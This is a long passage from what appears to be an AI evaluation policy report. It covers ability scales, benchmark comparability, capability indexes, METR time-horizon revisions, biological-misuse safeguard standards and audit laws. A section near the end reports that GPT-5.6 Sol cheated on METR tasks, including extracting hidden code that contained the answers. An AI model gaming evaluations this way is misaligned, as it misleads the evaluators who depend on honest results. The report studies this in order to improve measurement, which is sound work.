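Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of the 15 models, they trained a small statistical predictor on the ratings of some questions and the model's results on them. They measured each predictor's accuracy by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

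The average was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A much larger predictor, a language model trained on the question text, did equally well on familiar tasks but reached only 0.79 on new tasks, and its accuracy fell further on new benchmarks. It also needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model, while the predictor that used the ratings needed about four seconds on an ordinary processor.

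These are good results for 19 numbers per question, but they support the ratings more directly than the ability levels. The predictor learned a separate way of combining all 19 numbers for each model, so a reader who knew only that a model had an ability of 4.3 might predict less well. Zhou and colleagues also found that moving to new benchmarks reduced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.11 for models trained to reason at length, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. This is a drawback for assessing frontier models, most of which now reason this way.

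The questions also differ from most tests of dangerous abilities. They are written, with answers that a grader can mark right or wrong, and the current rubrics don't cover images, robotics or navigation.

### A scale that could outlast its tests

When a benchmark becomes too easy, its replacement normally starts a new series of scores. Testers using demand scales could rate the replacement's questions with the same rubrics and place its results on the old scale. They could also reuse questions from a retired benchmark that still separate weaker models.

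Adding new models doesn't change the scale either. In item response theory, a question's estimated difficulty depends on which models have answered it, so the estimate can change when new models are added. Zhou and colleagues calculate each model's ability only from its own results. If someone added questions at levels 7 and 8, older models would probably fail nearly all of them, and their ability scores would barely change.

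The battery will need harder questions. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few high-quality questions are at level 5 or above. They gave some models abilities above 5 by extrapolating from a curve, which they fitted on the assumption that every model would fail completely at level 20. Nobody has written questions at that level, but the assumption carries half the weight in the fit, so the estimates for the best models depend partly on it.

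The scale's stability also depends on the rubrics and the rater. To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the paper's authors rated a sample of 900 questions, with three rating each question. Where their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the question until they agreed. GPT-4o's agreement with these consensus ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, averaged 0.83, and a much smaller Llama model averaged 0.74.

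At least two models can apply the rubrics about as consistently as people can. But the people who checked the ratings had also helped write the paper, and they found some questions beyond their expertise. The models could also agree because they make the same mistakes, especially on the hardest questions, where human checks are weakest.

GPT-4o rated the questions, helped to grade the answers and was one of the 15 models tested in the study. Its successes were the easiest to predict, but Llama 3.1 405B came close, so this may not reflect any bias. As a simple precaution, future tests could use a different model as the rater.

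If a new rater placed every question half a level higher than the old one did, every model would seem to have gained half a level of ability without improving. Testers could detect this by having both raters rate the same old questions as an anchor. They would need to keep the old ratings and, ideally, a working copy of the old rater. A copy is easier to keep if the rater is a model with public weights, because a company can withdraw a commercial model.

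Other researchers have begun adapting the scales. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reuses the questions and ratings in a study of models' propensities, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the dimensions to choose smaller sets of test questions. It describes a rating as how much an ability contributes to success on a task, which is not quite the same as how much of the ability the task demands. A simple question might depend entirely on arithmetic while demanding very little of it. Raters using the two definitions could therefore give the same question different levels on the same dimension.

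*ADeLe v1.0*, the project's public platform from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, describes a community started by researchers at Cambridge, Microsoft Research and Princeton. Zhou and colleagues expect this community to add scales and, if necessary, revise the rubrics. They want it to be open about whether new versions are compatible with old ones. Each published ability would therefore need a note of the rubric version and the rater.

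### A common standard for biological safeguards

Neither Irregular's procedure nor the demand scales measure how well a developer prevents misuse. Irregular expressly leaves out tests of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, addresses this problem. It has received extensive feedback but no formal peer review.

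The lack of an agreed standard has had practical effects. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the public release of Anthropic's Fable model led to fears that users could get around its safeguards, and US officials improvised by raising their concerns informally. GovAI makes seven recommendations under four principles.

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| **Comparability across companies** (1 and 2) | Report performance on shared benchmarks, by type of biological risk, along with how often the safeguards block harmless requests. Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model does when they succeed. |
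| **The deployment environment** (3) | Judge the safeguards separately for each major way of offering the model. |
| **Safeguards that change** (4 and 5) | Specify how requirements become stricter as the model gives more biological help, even within one capability tier. Report how the company reassesses its safeguards after new findings. |
| **Legitimate science** (6 and 7) | Give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more scientifically capable. Add other oversight if this access relaxes the model's restrictions. |

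GovAI asks for several figures because a single refusal rate doesn't show how often a model refuses harmless requests or how hard its safeguards are to bypass. Suppose model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and 12% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 94% and 2% respectively. These rates make A look safer and B more useful, but B may be safer against a determined attacker if an expert needs forty hours to bypass its safeguards and only four to bypass A's.

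Suitable benchmarks have begun to appear. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a refusal benchmark built around the conflict between safety and usefulness in biology. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 pairings of a model and a harness and found that frontier models missed many concealed threats. A request can use innocent language while the hazard lies in the attached data, such as a genetic sequence. Models working as agents sometimes found such hazards when they could examine the biological details. The harness can therefore change the result of a safeguard test as well as a capability test, so a common standard would have to specify the harness or require testers to report it.

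*BioSecBench-Refusal* also argues against holding an open consumer assistant to the same standard as a platform for verified scientists. It labels each task by biosafety level and type of risk, among other things, so developers can choose suitable refusal rates for each setting. GovAI similarly recommends judging each deployment separately. Under that approach, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 would need separate safeguard findings.

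GovAI's fourth recommendation would change how developers use capability thresholds. Under a simple threshold, a model that has just entered a tier and one near the top of it can have the same safeguards, even though safeguards that are adequate for the first may be inadequate for the second. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 95% of them, leaving 50 who get the help they want. If 2% of those 50 succeed in causing harm, the expected number of successes is 1. If a better model in the same tier doubled that success rate to 4%, the safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of the attempts to keep the expected number at 1. These numbers are invented, and real developers know neither the number of attackers nor their success rates with any precision.

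GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results from all of a deployment's protections, including access controls and monitoring after release. Each level would help evaluators judge whether a deployment was adequately protected against a particular kind of attacker. A level might be enough against a curious novice but not a well-funded group. GovAI describes this framework as preliminary because current evaluations focus on the safeguards in the model itself.

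Combining individual results into one level will be difficult. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists kinds of safeguards, such as removing hazardous material from the training data, but does not identify the best combination. It notes that measuring how well safeguards resist new attacks is still an active area of research. Two evaluators could agree on every individual result and still assign different composite levels because they weighted the results differently.

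A safeguard level would also need to be reported with a capability finding, since weak safeguards matter less on a model that can't help anyone build a weapon. *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard, developed with 23 experts from governments, companies and elsewhere, for reporting chemical and biological capability tests. If developers followed both standards, readers would have better evidence about what a model can do and how hard it is to misuse.

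### Where the cut scores come from

| | Irregular | Zhou and colleagues | GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What receives a level** | A model's skill at one type of task | A model's ability on each of 18 scales | The safeguards of one deployment |
| **Source of the cut** | A success rate chosen in advance, followed by a threat model | An even chance of success at a demand level defined by the rubric | How much the model helps, and which attackers the safeguards must stop |
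| **Who sets it** | The evaluator, with threat models suited to the client | The researchers who write the rubrics | Developers, unless a shared standard takes over |

All of these cutoffs involve judgement, and none comes from counting actual harms. The 50% point used by Zhou and colleagues is a convention in psychological testing, unrelated to danger. They criticize safety evaluators for using capability levels that nobody has defined or scaled. Their own scales are better defined, but a regulator told that a model has an ability of 4.3 in natural science would still have to decide whether that is too high.

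The people who set a cut may also benefit from where it falls. A developer saves money if its requirements rise slowly with capability, while an evaluator may win clients by choosing a convenient success rate. Fixing the cut before testing, or having several parties agree on it, would make such choices harder to hide. NTI, a nonprofit concerned with nuclear and biological threats, and Concordia AI have launched a working group on biological capability evaluations with experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Such a group could at least agree on common tasks and difficulty levels, even if governments later disagreed about how much risk to accept.

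### A result near the cut

Suppose a scheme assigns level 3 to any model that can solve at least half of a certain kind of task. Testers draw 20 such tasks at random, and a model solves 11 of them, or 55%. The model gets level 3, but the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 34% to 74%, so the true rate could be well below or well above the 50% threshold.

If the model's true rate is 55%, it will solve nine or fewer of the 20 tasks in about 25% of tests and be placed at level 2 instead of level 3. Two laboratories that each drew their own 20 tasks would assign this model different levels about 37% of the time, even with identical methods. A model with a true rate of 45% belongs at level 2 but would reach level 3 in about 41% of tests.

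The interval narrows slowly as the test grows. With 110 successes in 200 tasks, it is about 48% to 62%, which still includes the 50% cut. At the same success rate, testers would need about 385 tasks before the whole interval lay above the cut. That many may be impractical if each task is a simulated cyberattack or a day of laboratory work.

Running the same tasks again is cheaper but less informative. In the invented hacking example, the model succeeded in 8 of 50 attempts at difficulty 4. If the attempts were independent, the interval would be about 8% to 29%, which includes the 10% cut. But the model attempted only ten tasks, five times each, and it might have solved one every time, another three times, and the other eight never. More runs would show how reliably it solves those two tasks, but not how many other tasks of the same difficulty it could solve.

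If testers report both levels whenever the interval includes the cutoff, a model given 20 tasks would be clearly above a 50% cutoff only if it solved at least 15, and clearly below it only if it solved 5 or fewer. For results from 6 to 14, the scheme would need a rule set in advance to decide which level's safeguards apply.

This problem affects the demand scales less because they use so many questions. Llama's score of 4.3 in natural science, for example, is based on about 3,800. The main uncertainty is in the ratings. If the rater consistently rated questions half a level too high, the ability estimate would be wrong, and adding thousands more questions would narrow its interval without correcting the error.

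## Benchmark scores: comparing sources and joining tests into one index

Most people who compare AI models rely on benchmark scores from developers' announcements, public leaderboards and research papers instead of running their own tests. To place those scores on a common scale, they need to know who ran each test and under what conditions, but publishers often leave this out.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this information is public. Its database combines benchmark descriptions, test-run records and model information. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organizations, and is biased towards English-language tests and frontier-scale models.

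It is hard to work out which results belong together, because one model can appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", and one benchmark name can cover several tests. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH may refer to the accuracy that the testing company Artificial Analysis reported on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500. Another tester's MATH score might cover different questions. Reuel and colleagues therefore file each score under a path that runs from the family of benchmarks down to the exact metric.

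### Gaps in the public record

Only one party, either the developer or an outsider, has reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the database, so readers have no second score for comparison. Developer-only reporting is most common for tests of agents (15.1%) and general ability (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

When a second score exists, it often disagrees with the first. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organizations had reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. They also give a rate of 7.2%, but its denominator is all pairs of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporter. Many of those pairs probably have no directly comparable scores, because two organizations can test the same model on the same benchmark but publish different metrics. The 51.9% is a better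 guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small and unrepresentative sample.

The 5% threshold is also the same for every benchmark, however many questions it has. Suppose a model can answer 70% of a large pool of questions, and two laboratories each test it on 100 questions drawn at random. Their scores would differ by more than five percentage points about 40% of the time by chance alone. With 1,000 questions each, this would happen only about 1% of the time. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be noise, and the threshold can't separate these from the ones that reflect real differences in prompts, tools or settings.

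Readers usually can't investigate a disagreement either, because 96.5% of the entries lack at least one field needed to repeat the test. Reuel and colleagues require only two such fields for ordinary benchmarks, the temperature and the maximum output length. For tests of agents, they also require the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, but every agent entry lacks the plan and the limits. On 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

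A reader who finds scores of 71% and 78% for one model, with no settings for either, can't tell which one belongs on a common scale. A missing field doesn't make a score wrong, since the developer may have kept the settings in its own files or described them in text that was never entered in the database. A complete entry doesn't guarantee a repeatable result either, because the minimum requirements leave out details such as the hardware.

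### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can still join published scores if enough models have been tested on more than one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses such overlaps to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one numerical scale. Three of the paper's authors work at Epoch AI, a research organization, and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the work and makes some of the models on the scale. Epoch uses a rescaled version of the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates with new results.

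The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. This is the same curve as in the demand scales, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. But the difficulties come from the models' scores instead of from a rater who reads the questions. The slope is steeper when a benchmark's questions are closer in difficulty.

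The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are all unknown, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a small penalty to discourage extreme values. This takes a few seconds. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a full table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models do little to connect one benchmark with another.

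The scores alone don't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix both by giving one benchmark, an older test of common-sense reasoning called WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The choice is arbitrary, but it lets people compare estimates made from different data.

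A small example shows how the joining works. Suppose benchmarks A and B both have a slope of 1, and only one model has taken both. It scores 50% on A and 20% on B. Rearranging the formula gives the distance between its capability and each difficulty:

$$C - D_A = \ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0 \qquad C - D_B = \ln\frac{0.2}{0.8} \approx -1.39$$

B is therefore 1.39 units harder than A. Now a new model scores 50% on B and has never taken A. Its capability must equal B's difficulty, which is 1.39 units above A's, so its predicted score on A is

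$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.39}} \approx 0.80$$

The prediction of 80% depends heavily on the shared model. If that model's 20% on B came from 10 correct answers out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 11% to 33%, and the prediction for the newcomer could be anywhere from 67% to 89%. A different shared model that scored 50% on A and 40% on B would imply that B is only slightly harder, and the newcomer's predicted score on A would fall to 60%. With many shared models, the fitted difference in difficulty falls somewhere between the differences they imply individually.

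The compromise is weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on these, where the curve is almost flat, so large differences in capability barely change the score. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such tests. The estimates should improve as better models take these tests, but anyone who used the early estimates to set an assurance level would then have to move it.

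The method resembles the item response theory used in school testing, but it works with average scores on whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, its questions would count roughly twice as much, although the models' answers would be the same. The makers of an index can therefore change its results by grouping the same questions differently.

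### Reading the index

In the December 2025 estimates, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, in its "high" setting, has 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one extra unit of capability raises a score from 50% to about 73%. Ho and colleagues concede that a number like 2.65 means little by itself, and suggest comparing it with familiar gaps, such as the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or converting it into a time horizon.

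METR developed the time horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR (2026) stressed that the time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between the two scales. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The resulting conversion is

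$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C_m - 4.58}$$

with the horizon in minutes. For GPT-5, this gives about 181 minutes. METR's own estimate was 138 minutes when the paper came out, and it rose to 214 the following month, after METR revised its tests. The conversion lands between the two figures, which is respectable for a prediction from unrelated benchmarks. But METR's revision also reduced GPT-4's horizon, so a line fitted to the new figures would probably be steeper. One half of this mapping was out of date within about two months.

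Ratios of growth rates are easier to interpret than single scores because the arbitrary units cancel out. In a November 2026 study of Anthropic, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of the company's models had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The ratio still depends on the choice of benchmarks. The study used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, so its figures aren't interchangeable with Epoch's.

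A change of pace is also hard to detect in such data. When Ho and colleagues tested their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average. METR's estimate may well be more reliable, but this result is a reason not to read too much into a bend in one curve.

### What a single number leaves out

The index assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but assume it for simplicity. The assumption works fairly well in practice. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains an average of 81% of the variation.

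The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A separate analysis of much the same data found that two numbers, general capability and "Claudiness", explained most of the variation. Claudiness is a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common in Claude models.

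Two models with the same index score can therefore have different strengths, which is a serious problem for anyone deriving danger levels from the index. A model with high Claudiness might be good at hacking but poor at guiding laboratory work that depends on images. The index would rank it level with a model that had the opposite profile.

Developers' findings already differ by subject. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. No single cut score on a capability index could produce all three findings, because each model would have only one index score. A separate cut score for each subject would help a little, but it would still treat all models with the same index score alike. The index's benchmarks also favour subjects such as mathematics and reasoning, and few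 resemble a cyberattack or an attempt to grow a pathogen.

An index could still be useful for the Frontier Model Forum's comparison of a new model with an older one already judged safe. It would help testers decide when to run specific tests, and those tests would determine the assurance level.

### Old models with new scores

A model's score can change long after its developer has finished it. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its first set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.0, with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. It updated 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that models could exploit. METR also switched testing software, then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models.

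| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4 (March 2023 version)** | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| **GPT-4 (November 2023 version)** | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| **GPT-5** | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The change in the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes on the old tasks and from 170 to 729 on the new ones. The interval narrowed mainly because METR had more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer. It remains wide, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

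Comparisons between models changed more. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of the later GPT-4 version on the old tasks and 59 times on the new ones. The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131, although the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. These shifts illustrate why school testers have long warned against changing a test while using it to measure change.

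If a regulator had set the boundary between two levels at three hours, GPT-5 would have moved up a level in January without becoming more capable. Old figures also stay in circulation after a revision. METR publishes its current estimates on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which labels the two versions clearly and keeps a dated list of changes. But one explanation on that page still gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which matches the estimate from the old tasks.

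METR changed its figures again in March 2026, this time without running any new tests. It calculates a horizon by fitting the same kind of curve as the Epoch index, except that difficulty is the logarithm of human working time and each model has its own slope. METR had mistakenly included a penalty on steep slopes, which flattened the curves and made the horizons of strong models too long.

According to a March note from METR (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Aigazine had reported in February as about 14.5 hours, fell by about a sixth to 11 hours and 59 minutes. The error was small compared with the uncertainty in the original estimate, whose confidence interval ran from 6 to nearly 98 hours. But anyone who had copied the original figure into a table of levels needed to know about the correction.

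The note also shows how much the result depends on choices that are not mistakes. Excluding the tasks whose instructions are public would reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, so METR suspects the drop mostly reflects the influence of a few tasks. Giving Opus 4.6 a perfect record on tasks shorter than 15 minutes would also lower its horizon, from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would be better. This happens because the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve. Without them, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% sooner.

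METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these choices. It often accounts for a factor of two in either direction.

The time scale has uneven steps too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results from 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a regulator defined levels by equal multiples of time, models would pass through some levels almost at once and take far longer to reach others.

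By February 2026, METR was already describing the new set of tasks as nearly saturated. None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and since May METR has warned on its page of estimates that results above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, was published on November 20. It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

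These additions address a weakness, because the earlier tasks were mostly software problems that a computer could score. They also change what the horizon measures, which was mainly programming and now includes research judgement. Readers who combine the old and new horizons in a single trend could therefore mistake the change in subject for a slowdown.

Correcting a benchmark's questions causes similar difficulties. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems, down from an original 50. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 and all 20 were still in the new set, its score would rise from 40% to about 47% without the model solving any more problems. Faulty problems can also limit scores, since a correct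 answer gets no credit if the answer key is wrong.

The correction can't explain most of the progress on Tier 4. According to QbitAI, the best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected problems. A gap that large leaves little doubt that models improved, but if an old score and a new one differed by only seven points, the correction might explain the difference.

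Composite indexes have versions as well. Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, to version 4.3 on September 7, 2026. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shared the lead on the new version with a score of 53. Readers can compare this score with others on version 4.3, but comparing it with a score from an earlier version would mix changes in the index with differences between models.

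### What counts as a success

Testers can also get very different results from the same model, tasks and runs. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

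| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Count it as failure** (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| **Leave those attempts out** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| **Count it as success** | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had not found a shortcut. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is why the interval for that estimate is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

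The rule for scoring cheating also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that an estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. If cheating counts as success, Sol's estimate is many times that of Opus 4.6. Depending on the rule, a buyer choosing the most capable model or a regulator looking for the most dangerous one could reach different conclusions from the same runs.

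METR could still conclude that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A level can therefore be fairly secure even when the score that should support it is unusable, as long as the threshold is far away and other evidence supports the same conclusion. In this case the evidence came partly from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

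GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle environments, all of which people can solve, depended on the harness. On the day OpenAI launched the model, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores: 62.7% on its Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

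The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, because the Standard harness is the same for every developer. The 99.9% score is more informative about what Astra can do with good support. A safety assessor would usually want this higher figure, since people who misuse a model can also build better software around it. Comparing one model's score on the Standard harness with another model's score on a harness adapted to that other model would be a mistake, as would presenting the two Astra scores as progress over time.

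If a common scale set a cutoff at 80%, Astra would fall above or below it depending on the harness, so the level would have to come with the rule that produced it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an entry might read "11.3 hours (5 to 40), Time Horizon 1.1, cheating counted as failure". This is less convenient than a single grade, but readers can immediately see that it should not be listed in the same column as a figure that counts cheating as success.

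Recording the rule also shows how much work a later conversion would take. METR had the results of every attempt by Sol and knew which ones involved cheating, so it could produce three estimates under different rules just by recalculating. It could correct its curve-fitting mistake the same way. Changing the harness or the tasks requires running the model again, which may be impossible. When METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, it estimated new horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

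## Audit laws and government testing bodies: whose results count where

A developer that pays for a careful test wants every authority to accept the result, but authorities ask for different things. Suppose a Californian company has annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, which makes it a "large frontier developer" under both California and Illinois law. It also does business in New York and the European Union, and it is one of six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026.

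As of December 2026, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act bind this company, and it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require yearly audits from January 2028. California is setting up a system for vetting auditors but is not requiring anyone to hire them.

The table relies on the statutes for Illinois (Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) and California (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)).

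| Scheme | Who assesses | Against what | How often | Level of assurance named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53** | The developer | Its own published framework | With each new or substantially modified model; every three months, by default, for risks from internal use | None; no audit required |
| **New York RAISE Act** | The developer | Its own published framework | On a similar pattern to California's | None; no audit required |
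| **Illinois SB 315** | An independent auditor, on top of the developer's own assessments | The Act's rules on frameworks, including whether the developer follows its own | Yearly from 2028 | None; the report states whether the company "substantially complied" |
| **California SB 813** | Auditors designated by the state | Criteria due by January 2028 | Voluntary | None |
| **California AB 1405** | Registered auditors only, from 2029 | "Widely recognized industry standards", where suitable ones exist | Whenever someone commissions an audit | None |
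| **EU AI Act and Code** | The developer, often with outside evaluators | State-of-the-art methods and the developer's own risk tiers | Before release, with later updates | None |
| **White House accord** | Outside auditors or evaluators | The developer's internal controls | No enforceable timetable | None |

Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a system. DLA Piper (2026) sees an emerging national standard for transparency, whereas Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a growing patchwork. The laws' definitions of catastrophic risk fit the first view. California and Illinois both define it as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company can therefore write much the same framework and model report for both states.

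The details still differ. Illinois requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable and gives the company 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. California also requires the company to publish its model report, while similar disclosures under the EU AI Act go directly to regulators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). When a company reports the same tests under both laws, outsiders may therefore see only the California report.

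### What an Illinois auditor will report

The Illinois law is the first in the United States to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may forbid copying or insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises.

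The report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the rules, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which should give readers some of the information they need to place the audit on the AAL scale.

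A regulator will learn little from a favourable report about how dangerous the company's models are, because the auditor checks compliance with a framework that the company wrote. Suppose one developer adds safeguards once 10% of novices can complete a hazardous task with a model's help, and another waits until 50% can. If both follow their own rules, honest auditors will report substantial compliance by both. To compare the risks, the regulator would have to go back to the frameworks, where it would face the same problems of wording as with CB-1 and High.

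The same phrase can also stand for different amounts of evidence. "Substantially complied" is a direct opinion, the form that accountants use for reasonable assurance, but the statute doesn't say how much checking must support it. One auditor might give this opinion after reading the records of two model launches and interviewing three managers, while another might give it after examining every launch and repeating some of the tests. The first audit might be close to AAL-1 and the second close to AAL-2.

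The penalties give developers only a weak incentive to choose the more thorough audit. A company that skips its audit faces a civil penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million or more, so paying the fine could cost less than commissioning one. Embarrassment and lost customers may deter companies more than the fine does.

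### Clauses that accept other schemes' work

Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois Act has a clause that accepts an audit or assessment because another state or country accepted it. The Illinois Act's duties apply in addition to those under other laws. A developer can still send the same document to two authorities if the document meets both sets of requirements, but each authority judges it for itself. Both states let a developer put the required information in its system card instead of a separate report.

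Both laws allow for federal rules. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it aims to address catastrophic risk and its incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and California treats it as complying with the state's incident reporting section to the extent that it follows them. If it breaks the federal rules, it also violates the California law. The developer must still publish its framework and model reports.

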